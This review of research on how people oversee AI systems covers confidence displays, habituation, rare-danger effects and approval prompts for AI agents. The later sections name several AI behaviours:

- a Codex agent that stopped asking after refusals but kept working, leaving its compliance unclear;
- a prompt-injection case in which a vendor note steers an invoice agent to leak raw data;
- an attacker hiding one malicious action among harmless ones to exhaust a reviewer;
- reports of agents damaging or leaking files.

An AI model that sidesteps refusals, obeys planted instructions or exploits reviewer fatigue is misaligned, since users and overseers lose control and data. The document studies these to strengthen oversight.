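A confidence display that changes from moment to moment can also help people correct a decision they have already made. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 landing approaches in a motion simulator, with a decision aid for detecting and handling ice. Fifteen pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other 15 saw a continually updated estimate of its confidence.

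The pilots with the updated estimate had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice across 420 approaches in each group. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they judged the aid's accuracy more precisely.

Knowing the aid's overall reliability, like seeing the constant display in the earlier example, may help a pilot decide how far to trust the aid in general, but not whether to trust it on a particular approach. The pilots could also see and feel how the aircraft responded, and a falling confidence estimate gave them a reason to take that evidence seriously. An updated estimate is less useful to someone approving a deletion, because the command may finish before the estimate changes.

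### Better-placed trust without better decisions

People can learn to trust an AI more when it is more reliable without making better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction, then chose whether to keep it or use the AI's. They earned 5 cents for each right answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

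Half the participants saw a confidence score in the form "correct 7 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". The researchers confirmed that the scores were well calibrated, and they chose equal numbers of cases from five confidence levels between 50% and 100%.

Participants who saw the scores used the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%. Those who didn't see the scores used it about equally often at every confidence level. The scores therefore helped people rely on the AI more when it was more likely to be right, but final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups.

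On a question with two possible answers, a calibrated system's confidence never falls below 50%, because the system would then give the other answer. Someone who knows nothing else about the case should accept the advice at every confidence level. A low score is useful only to a person who can do better than the AI on the cases that get low scores:

person's accuracy on those cases > AI's accuracy on those cases

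Suppose the AI is right on 55% of the cases where it displays 55% confidence. A person who would get 65% of those cases right alone would gain 10 percentage points of accuracy by ignoring the AI, while a person who would get 52% right would lose 3.

In the income task, people working alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI did better at every confidence level. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, so people's own answers were no better than the AI's. When the AI was very confident, people usually agreed with it already, so the confidence score changed few decisions. Similarly, in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers did worst on the dangerous commands that the automated check had missed.

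Zhang and her co-authors tried to give some participants an advantage over the AI by training a version without marital status, the most informative fact, and telling those participants that only they could see it. This did not significantly change how much people relied on the AI. But marital status added little, since the AI was right on 83% of ordinary test cases without it and 84% with it.

People did much better in an experiment where they had knowledge of their own. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked 132 people to identify objects such as bears, boats and clocks in distorted photographs. An AI shaded each of 16 possible answers in green, using darker shades for answers it rated more likely. When its confidence was low, it shaded several answers lightly.

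Participants were more accurate with the AI than without it, even when the AI was worse at the task than they were. Their accuracy came close to a theoretical maximum, the share of images that either the person or the AI identified correctly alone. The researchers credit people's skill at recognising everyday objects, the feedback after every image, and the requirement that participants rate their own confidence. Everyone who saw the AI's answers also saw the confidence shading, so the experiment doesn't show how much the shading contributed.

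### Doubt in words

Language models can express doubt in the answer itself, and the wording may affect what people do. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people to answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half the questions. For some participants, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for others, half began with an impersonal one such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

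People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less and gave more correct answers than people who saw no hedges. In an exploratory analysis, the improvement appeared to come from less over-reliance on wrong answers, though some over-reliance remained. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

The improvement is surprising because the researchers placed the hedges at random, on right answers as well as wrong ones. If participants had only become more suspicious of hedged answers, they would have rejected as many right answers as wrong ones and gained nothing. But they could follow links and search elsewhere, so the hedges may have prompted them to check, and thus worked partly as a forcing function. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly prompt people to check correct answers.

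Small differences in wording can go with large differences in reliance. *Relying on the Unreliable* measured reliance for dozens of phrases, some of which appear below.

| Phrase before the answer | Share of people who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
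| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses to each phrase. With so few responses, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be chance, though the gap between "not sure" and "certain" is too large to be. People also relied on "I would answer it's" about as much as on "I'm fairly sure it's", so they can take an answer with no stated confidence as a fairly confident one.

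Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, measured by the probability it assigned to each answer. Users don't normally see this probability. In one set of experiments, people read the models' usual explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They overestimated the models' accuracy, and their estimates were worse than the models' probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

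In a second set, the researchers had the models write explanations of three lengths, worded to express low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Among only the explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging the answers on both counts. Much of the information people lacked was therefore already in the model but missing from its ordinary wording.

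The study measured what people believed about the answers, and the income experiment shows that better-placed trust doesn't always improve decisions. The study tested GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, and newer models may have better or worse internal estimates.

A display can also mark the doubtful part of an answer. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) describes an AI search tool that coloured vehicle measurements in its answers according to the model's confidence. Kim and colleagues interpret this experiment and a similar one with computer code as support for showing uncertainty, especially when the estimates are well calibrated. An approval prompt could similarly colour the name of the folder that a command would delete, giving the reviewer something specific to check.

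### When the system is confidently wrong

An overconfident display can make people more certain without making them much more accurate. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered ten questions, then answered them again after seeing a language model's answers. About 380 saw only the answers, and a similar number also saw the model's confidence.

| What people saw | Accuracy | Average confidence |
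|---|---|---|
| AI answer | 63.0% → 69.0% | 66.7% → 77.7% |
| AI answer and its confidence | 62.4% → 69.9% | 68.5% → 84.5% |

Accuracy rose by 6.0 points without the confidence display and 7.5 points with it. People's own confidence rose by 11 points without the display and 16 with it. Those who saw the display ended up about 15 points more confident than they should have been, compared with about 9 points for those who saw only the answers. People who are that confident have less reason to open a file or ask a colleague.

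Accurate confidence displays can also have a drawback. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment in which Radensky and colleagues varied how well a music recommendation system's stated confidence matched its accuracy. Accurate signals increased trust the most without encouraging over-reliance, but people could still reject good recommendations.

Agreement among several AIs can also act as a confidence display, even without a number. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 people make predictions about income, reoffending and dating with advice from one or more AIs, each right 70% of the time. People were more accurate with three AIs than with one, but five brought no further gain. When the AIs mostly agreed, people over-relied on them. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people.

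How much weight agreement deserves depends on whether the AIs make the same mistakes. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a unanimous answer to a yes-or-no question is right with probability

0.7³ ÷ (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 93%

If the AIs always make the same mistakes, a unanimous answer is right only 70% of the time. Tsuchiya and Baba drew their AIs from a single set of models trained on the same 500 cases, so the true figure probably lies between the two. A reviewer who sees three matching answers can't easily tell which figure is closer.

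Developers can often correct overconfidence by checking how often past answers at each confidence level were right. If answers marked 90% have been right 70% of the time, the display can show 70% instead. This makes the number more accurate but doesn't help the reviewer tell which answers in that group are wrong. The correction may also fail when new cases differ from the old ones.

Another remedy is for the system to decline questions it can't answer correctly. Suppose there are 200 such questions in a set of 1,000. If the system guesses on 180 of them, reviewers have 180 wrong answers to find, compared with 50 if it guesses on 50 and declines the rest. Confident wording could also make the guesses look reliable.

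### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

A system could use confidence to decide which cases a person sees, accepting the rest automatically. Developers can apply the same idea to human ratings of AI answers. The effect on accuracy is

share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

With the varying display from the first example, the system would send people the 20 answers marked 40%. Overall accuracy would rise from 80% to 85% if people got 65% of those cases right, but fall to 78% if they got only 30% right. In the income task, where the AI was more accurate than people at every confidence level, sending people the low-confidence cases would have made the results worse.

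Sorting can save time even when it doesn't improve accuracy, as it did for people with graded alarms, who left most red alerts unchecked. But two of the 16 red alerts were false, so a person who acted on 63% of the red alerts without checking would have made about one needless repair.

People also use confidence scores to decide whether to delegate a case before seeing the AI's answer. Half of the participants in the income experiment had to make this choice. They were more likely to delegate when the score was high, just as the other participants were more likely to switch to the AI's answer. If the scores overstate the AI's accuracy, people who delegate this way have no chance to notice that an answer looks wrong.

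Sorting advice by confidence may be most attractive under a deadline. The students with graded alarms had only five seconds for each alert but made fewer mistakes than students with an ordinary alarm. However, neither that experiment nor the one by Rastogi and colleagues, which combined a confidence display with time limits, had a group with unlimited time, so they don't show whether the displays help more when people are in a hurry. Hurried people might also rely on the displayed confidence and skip the evidence.

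For rare but serious errors, the confidence score has to be extremely precise. At the costs assumed earlier ($1 for a check and $5,000 for a dangerous command), a check that catches half of all dangerous commands is worth making whenever more than one command in 2,500 is dangerous. A command marked 99.9% safe would still be worth checking, because one in 1,000 such commands would do harm. The reviewer could reasonably skip the check only if the command were marked at least 99.96% safe, and a label such as "high confidence" is much too vague to show whether it meets that threshold.

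If sorting sends people only the doubtful cases, nobody learns how often the confident ones are wrong. A company could fix this by also having people review a random sample of confident cases. For answers marked 90%, a sample of 400 would measure their true accuracy to within about three percentage points. For commands marked 99.96% safe, reviewers would have to examine about 7,500 in a row without finding a dangerous one before the company could be 95% sure the score was not too high.

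## Does repetition defeat careful review?

Repetition often makes reviewers less careful, but someone may approve a two-hundredth prompt without reading it for any of four reasons, which call for different remedies. They may have stopped noticing a screen they see so often (habituation), or they may be tired. They may have come to assume from experience that prompts are harmless. Or dangerous commands may be so rare that they need strong evidence before suspecting one. Any of these could help explain why Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and only 5% later.

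| Cause | What changes in the reviewer | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Looks less closely at a familiar screen | A screen that changes its appearance |
| Tiredness | Has less energy for any decision | Breaks and shorter sessions |
| Rarity | Needs stronger evidence to call something dangerous | Dangerous cases that come up more often |
| Learned belief | Expects approval to do no harm | Prompts that are right more often |

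### Screens people stop noticing

People start to tune out a warning almost at once. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning, and kept falling. Activity fell less when the warnings changed their appearance.

Some of the same researchers also ran a three-week experiment in which 102 students downloaded and ranked apps on their own Android phones. Before each download, a screen listed the permissions the app wanted. The researchers had told students never to accept four of these permissions, including one to delete their photos, and had tested whether they knew which four. At first, students refused 87% of the apps that asked for a forbidden permission. By the end, students whose screen always looked the same refused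 55%, while students whose screen kept changing refused 76%.

The researchers assigned the screens at random, so the 21-point gap is good evidence of habituation. Tiredness and the rarity of risky apps probably explain little of the decline, because students saw only about five screens a day and more than a third of those screens listed a forbidden permission. But refusals also fell by 11 points among students with the changing screens, perhaps because nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app. The analysis covered only risky apps, so it doesn't show whether the changing screens also made students refuse more safe ones.

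Habituation may carry over to screens that people have never seen. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users were less likely to consent when the request was polite or the buttons made clear they had a choice. The researchers suggest that software licence agreements have trained people to accept, so people agree more blindly the more a dialog looks like one. If so, people could carelessly approve a new prompt from its first day if it resembles older permission boxes.

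### Tired reviewers

The evidence that tiredness causes missed dangers is weaker than common sense suggests. In early experiments, Royal Air Force observers who watched a clock hand for an occasional double jump did worse after half an hour. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) looked for the same decline in real work, using 360 experts' readings of mammograms from more than a million women in England.

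The experts found cancer at the same rate throughout sessions of up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. As a session went on, their average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds, and the share of women they called back for more tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. Most of the drop in callbacks was fewer false alarms. In part of the data, two experts read the same batch in opposite orders and both showed this pattern, so easier cases at the end can't explain it.

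Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the experts became less willing to call women back, without becoming better or worse at recognising cancer. The same shift could lead to some deaths elsewhere. In a Norwegian study they describe, false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, but cancers found also fell by 5%. The English experts also chose their own pace and breaks, so they may have stopped when they felt tired, unlike a programmer who has to answer prompts until an agent finishes.

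In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) studied nurses on Sweden's medical advice line. They predicted in advance that tired nurses would rate cases as more urgent and would more often give the urgency rating they each used most. They compared nurses finishing a morning shift with colleagues who had just started an afternoon shift, and compared calls before and after breaks. In each main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely under no difference as under the predicted effect.

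Earlier research on decision fatigue includes a well-known finding that judges granted parole more often after a food break. The team criticises this research for giving researchers too much freedom to decide what counted as fatigue. But approval prompts are much more monotonous than calls to a nurse, each of which is a different conversation.

If programmers are like the mammogram readers, enforced breaks would lead them to refuse more safe commands without catching more dangerous ones. Rotating reviewers between tasks, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, might still protect their skills, but an employer should test whether it improves their decisions before relying on it.

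### Dangers too rare to expect

Even a fresh reviewer looking at a new screen tends to miss rare problems. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that made this effect widely known. When the researchers cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of the targets instead of 7%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less ready to report one (g = −1.80), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change (g = 0.13). The shift did not differ significantly between professional searchers and novices. Its average size may be overestimated, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

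It can be sensible to require stronger evidence before reporting a rare danger. Suppose the people in Wolfe's experiment had raised false alarms on 10% of target-free images when targets were common. If their ability to tell targets from non-targets stayed the same, the rise in misses from 7% to 30% would mean that false alarms fell to about 1.3%. In 1,000 images, 10 of which contained targets, they would miss 2.3 more targets on average but raise about 86 fewer false alarms. This would reduce the total harm unless a miss was more than about 38 times as harmful as a false alarm, which it easily could be if the target was a bomb or a command that erases a database.

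These experiments may overstate the problem for approval prompts, because many told people after every case whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments with this feedback, probably because people who repeatedly see "correct, no target" learn not to expect a target. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead applied a category more broadly as real examples became rarer. Nobody normally tells a programmer that an approved command was safe, though a session in which nothing goes wrong may have a similar effect.

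People may also miss rare targets because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, telling reviewers to be more suspicious may not be enough.

### Warnings people have learned to disbelieve

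A reviewer can read a prompt, understand it and still dismiss it because similar ones have been wrong. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Warnings about malware and phishing sites were nearly always right, but warnings that the browser could not verify a site's identity often came from harmless mistakes in the site's setup. The table shows how often people continued past each type of warning.

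| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Site identity not verified | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Chrome users continued past 82% of the most common kind of identity warning, but only 57% of the less common warnings about expired certificates. They also dismissed the most common kind fastest. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue, but people may also have learned that this warning rarely meant trouble. The data don't distinguish between these explanations, because the most familiar warning may also have been the least believable.

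Part of the gap between the browsers comes from how often they repeated warnings. Firefox could save a user's decision to accept a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Someone who turned back from one site but accepted another and visited it nine times would have continued past 50% of warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.

Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found in *Your Reputation Precedes You* that people's browsing history and a site's reputation affected whether they heeded Chrome's malware warnings. Changing the look of a warning would have little effect on someone who trusts the site more than the browser. Making false warnings rarer should help more, but people would need time to notice.

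### When doctors override drug alerts

Hospitals have unusually good evidence on whether people were right to dismiss a warning, because experts can check the patient's records afterwards. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode 46% to 96% of drug-safety alerts. Experts judged 29% to 100% of those overrides appropriate, depending on the study.

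An override rate, like an approval rate, is very weak evidence of the quality of the decisions. In one intensive-care study, doctors overrode about 87% of alerts about drug interactions, and experts judged none of those overrides appropriate. In another, doctors overrode 92% and experts judged 82% of the overrides appropriate. Each research team developed its own criteria, which may explain some of the difference.

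*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overridden drug-interaction alerts in American primary care and classified 68% of the overrides as appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure. The sample came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so it may not represent prescribers in general.

A doctor who overrides an alert may still act on it. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. The two most common reasons they gave, together 60% of the total, were that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose as recommended. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* notes that a doctor may override an alert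 and later stop one of the drugs or order a heart test because of it. But a doctor might pick "will monitor" because it is the quickest way to close the screen, so a hospital would need to check whether the monitoring took place.

### Growing approval of AI-written code

Reviewers of AI-written code also approve more as they gain experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of reviewers' reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

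The researchers favour habituation because the people who approved more also tended to comment less. But a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on, so justified trust could produce the same pattern. The main agents all received updates during the year, and the researchers did not measure whether the agents' code improved. Separating the two explanations would require knowing whether reviewers approved a growing share of the flawed changes they saw.

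### A model of limited capacity

If every review makes the next one less reliable, asking a person to check more actions can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a formula for the chance that a reviewer stops a dangerous action:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of reviews so far, and C is the number the reviewer can do before their reliability starts to fall. After that, each review lowers reliability by two percentage points until it reaches 20%. With C = 25, reliability is 100% up to the 25th review, 70% at the 40th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

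Turan applied the formula to 125 actions by a coding agent, 83 of which counted as dangerous. An automated guard scored the risk of each action and either allowed it or sent it to the simulated reviewer.

| Share of actions sent to the reviewer | Dangerous actions let through |
|---|---|
| 64% | 42% (about 35 of 83) |
| 100% | 57% (about 47 of 83) |

When the guard sends fewer actions to the reviewer, it lets some dangerous ones through without review. But the actions it does send reach the reviewer earlier in the queue, when the reviewer is more reliable, and in this simulation that benefit outweighed the guard's mistakes.

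The result depends on the order in which the reviewer sees the actions. If the riskiest came first, adding safer ones at the end could not make the earlier decisions worse. A company could sort requests this way if the requests can wait, but a coding agent usually needs an answer before it can continue.

The model also shows how an attacker might exploit a tired reviewer. If an attacker hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones, a guard that sends 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer would make the malicious one the 45th review, and the simulated reviewer would miss it 40% of the time. A guard that sends only 26% would make it about the 14th, when the simulated reviewer still catches everything.

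Turan assumed this curve rather than measuring it in people. Real reviewers make mistakes from the start, may recover after a break, and may not decline in a straight line. The mammogram readers' cancer detection didn't decline over 200 cases. About two-thirds of the actions in Turan's simulation were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work. The simulation shows that extra reviews could do harm, but a company can't use these figures to decide how many prompts to show.

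### Fewer prompts and planted dangers

Showing reviewers fewer prompts could help with all four causes if most of the removed prompts are safe. Poly and colleagues suggest that hospitals start with the kinds of alert that doctors usually have good reason to override, such as many warnings about duplicate drugs. If 10 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous and a company removes 900 safe ones, the share of dangerous prompts rises from 1% to 10%, and reviewers have less reason to assume that the next prompt is harmless.

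Most other methods for helping people find rare targets have not worked well. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having them work in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones, and the bursts also increased false alarms.

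Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, added planted targets to a search task. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, and after each planted T the screen showed them where it was. They found more of the real Ts without raising more false alarms. Airports do something similar by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of bags, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance.

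However, planted cases seem to help only with dangers that resemble them. In another experiment, students looked for Ts and Os. When all the planted targets were the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Planting only dangerous deletions might therefore do little to help reviewers notice a command that leaks passwords.

Becker and colleagues think planted cases work mainly by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone doesn't explain the benefit. Their view and the findings of Caruso and colleagues suggest telling reviewers about the planted dangers but not confirming every safe approval, because confirming each one could remind them how rare danger is. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection compared with having a second person read each scan. That is a demanding comparison,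 and planted cases could still help where a second reader costs too much.

Planting enough cases could itself add to the repetition. In the experiment with Ts, planted targets raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. A company with 1,000 prompts, 10 of them dangerous, would have to plant 320 more dangerous prompts to reach 25%. If it first removed 900 of the safe prompts, it would have to plant only 20.

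## Approval screens for AI agents

An AI agent's action is usually one step in a longer task, and an approval prompt often shows too little of the task for anyone to judge the step. Suppose an online shop asks an agent to remove the test accounts from its customer database. The agent searches for email addresses that contain "test", saves the 4,060 matching accounts in a list, and asks permission to delete every account on it. Of these, 4,000 are test accounts and the other 60 belong to customers, some with the surname Testa. Deleting an account also deletes its orders.

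The engineer who answers the prompt sees a command to delete the accounts on the list, which looks like what the shop asked for. The agent made the mistake earlier, when it chose its search term, and the command doesn't mention the orders. Unlike someone picking an ingredient from a photograph of a meal, the engineer doesn't have the evidence in front of them. The engineer also wants the job finished, and refusing means more work.

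### Steps that look harmless

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with an agent that prepares invoices. The user says that an outside auditor may receive only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so a reviewer would have to know how the agent made the file to see that sending it breaks the user's rule.

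The text of a command also may not show what it will do, as with `npm test`. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `cargo build`, which turns a programmer's code into a working program. If the code relies on a malicious outside component, the command can also read the programmer's private login key.

### 290 reports of damaged and leaked files

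Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm by an agent, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that nobody had shown to cause damage. Among the incidents and attacks where the chance of recovery was known, 40% caused some permanent loss.

Problems with human review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the action would do. Six reports involved both. Many reports had more than one cause, with mistakes by the AI model contributing to 168 and failures of the software's own restrictions contributing to 218.

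Clearer prompts could have directly helped in the 31 reports, about one in nine. In the other 74 reports with review problems, the user had turned the prompts off. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the number of prompts and how little information they contain. If so, some of these users might have left on prompts that were rarer and more useful.

The reports don't show how often human review fails, because people are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about an approval prompt that helped them prevent one. The researchers labelled the first 100 reports themselves, then had an AI agent label all 290 and checked its work.

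### What programmers say they check

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, and Anthropic's experiment with planted commands gives some reason to doubt them.

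About 77% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. The shop's engineer would probably pause at the word "delete". But the engineer expects a deletion, and checking the command wouldn't reveal the faulty search.

Work deadlines can override all of this. One interviewee said of having three hours to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything." The interviewee planned to let the agent write the code, test it and ship it if it worked.

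Rejecting an action can also fail to prevent the harm a person wanted to avoid. After another interviewee refused several requests from Codex, the agent stopped asking but continued the task, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. An agent that can't delete the shop's accounts might instead blank out the customers' details, causing much the same damage. Salerno and colleagues want screens to let people reject a whole approach as well as a single action.

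Developers also oversee agents without approval prompts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that they set limits in advance, plan with the agent, watch it work and review the results. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct.

That is risky when the tests don't cover the mistake. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. People readily noticed faults that made the checks fail but often missed those that passed, even when they felt very confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the fault but misread it. The shop's engineer could make the same mistake by confirming only that the website still works and that the test accounts are gone.

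### Rules that mostly say "ask"

People could avoid many prompts by deciding in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and follow-up tasks. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary and 7 were overreach, or actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as trying to buy a $25 airport lounge pass or read private messages.

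One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, an AI model let 8 of the necessary actions run and sent the other 10, including all the overreach, to the participant. The third group wrote a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

| Group | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when the screen asked |
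|---|---|---|---|
| Approved each action | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| Automated check first | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| Wrote their own rules | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. The difference from the group that approved each action was statistically significant, but the difference from the automated check was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan later added some participants to the rules group who were not randomly assigned, but the results were similar without these participants.

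The rules let few overreach actions through. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions to later prompts. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, users approved 133 at a prompt, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Some of those approvals were probably reasonable. Everyone in the rules group who saw a prompt about calling the airport to confirm a flight approved it, and a traveller might well welcome the call. Without that prompt, the approval rates in the table fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, so that action doesn't explain the gap.

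The way the rules filtered the prompts can't fully explain it either. People who had chosen "never" didn't see prompts for those actions, so those who did see them may have been more willing to approve. But even counting the actions that "never" rules blocked, 60% of overreaching actions ran among people in the rules group, compared with 40% among those who approved each action. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't test that.

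Participants also approved some actions they had earlier opposed. Before the task, they said how the assistant should handle some of the same actions. In 56 cases, a participant in the rules group had said "never" but later had an "ask" rule that sent the action to a prompt. The participant approved the action in 24 of those cases.

With the automated check, 7 of the 10 prompts people saw were overreach, compared with 7 of 18 in the group that saw every prompt. People with the check still refused no more of the overreach prompts. Overreach was common in both groups, however, so this doesn't show what would happen if a check removed most of the safe prompts from a session with very few dangerous ones.

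### Showing what an action would do

Prompts that show an action's consequences have produced more encouraging results. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 actions each, half of which broke the user's instructions. One group saw a short description of each action, and a second also saw its exact details, such as the file and recipient. A third also saw the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The last group's screen contained the same facts as the third's, but it linked the relevant events and showed their combined effect, for example that the file came from raw invoice data and would go to the auditor. It didn't show whether the action broke the user's instructions.

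The last column below is a rough estimate of discrimination from the group totals.

| Screen | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions refused | Median seconds | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 8% | 16 | 1.3 |
| Exact details | 43% | 10% | 23 | 1.4 |
| Instructions and full log | 33% | 13% | 39 | 1.6 |
| Stated consequence | 24% | 14% | 33 | 1.8 |

People became more cautious with each addition, but they also seem to have become better at telling unsafe actions from safe ones. Most of the improvement came from giving them the facts. Whether stating the consequence helped further is uncertain, because the results are consistent with anything from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more.

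Suppose these rates held for 1,000 prompts, 10 of them dangerous. Replacing the short description with the stated consequence would stop about three more dangerous actions, but it would also cause about 58 more needless refusals and, at the median times, take almost five more hours. That could be worthwhile for approving the deletion of customer accounts, but probably not for approving every command during an afternoon of programming. Real reviewers might do worse than the volunteers, who saw unsafe requests half the time.

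Stating the consequence made no difference when the violation depended on several linked steps. People who saw both the log and the stated consequence approved 7 of 30 such actions. The statement also has to be correct. Hossain and colleagues built software that traces where each file came from, and it identified 107 of 120 violations in a separate test. They didn't test whether people notice when a statement is wrong or incomplete.

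### Watching an agent use a screen

Some agents work through a web browser, clicking and typing as a person would, and the user can watch them. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports on people who supervised agents on web pages designed to manipulate visitors, for instance with hidden terms or unfavourable default choices. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the tricks when they supervised an agent than when they worked alone. However, they reported noticing fewer of the tricks, because they concentrated on the path the agent was taking. If the agent falls for a trick that it would normally avoid, the person may be less likely to see it.

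Reading a record of the agent's work afterwards is also unreliable. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to use a browser agent for several tasks at once. In one task, they had to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another, a participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in a takeaway order when the basket held only two.

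The researchers then designed a screen that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

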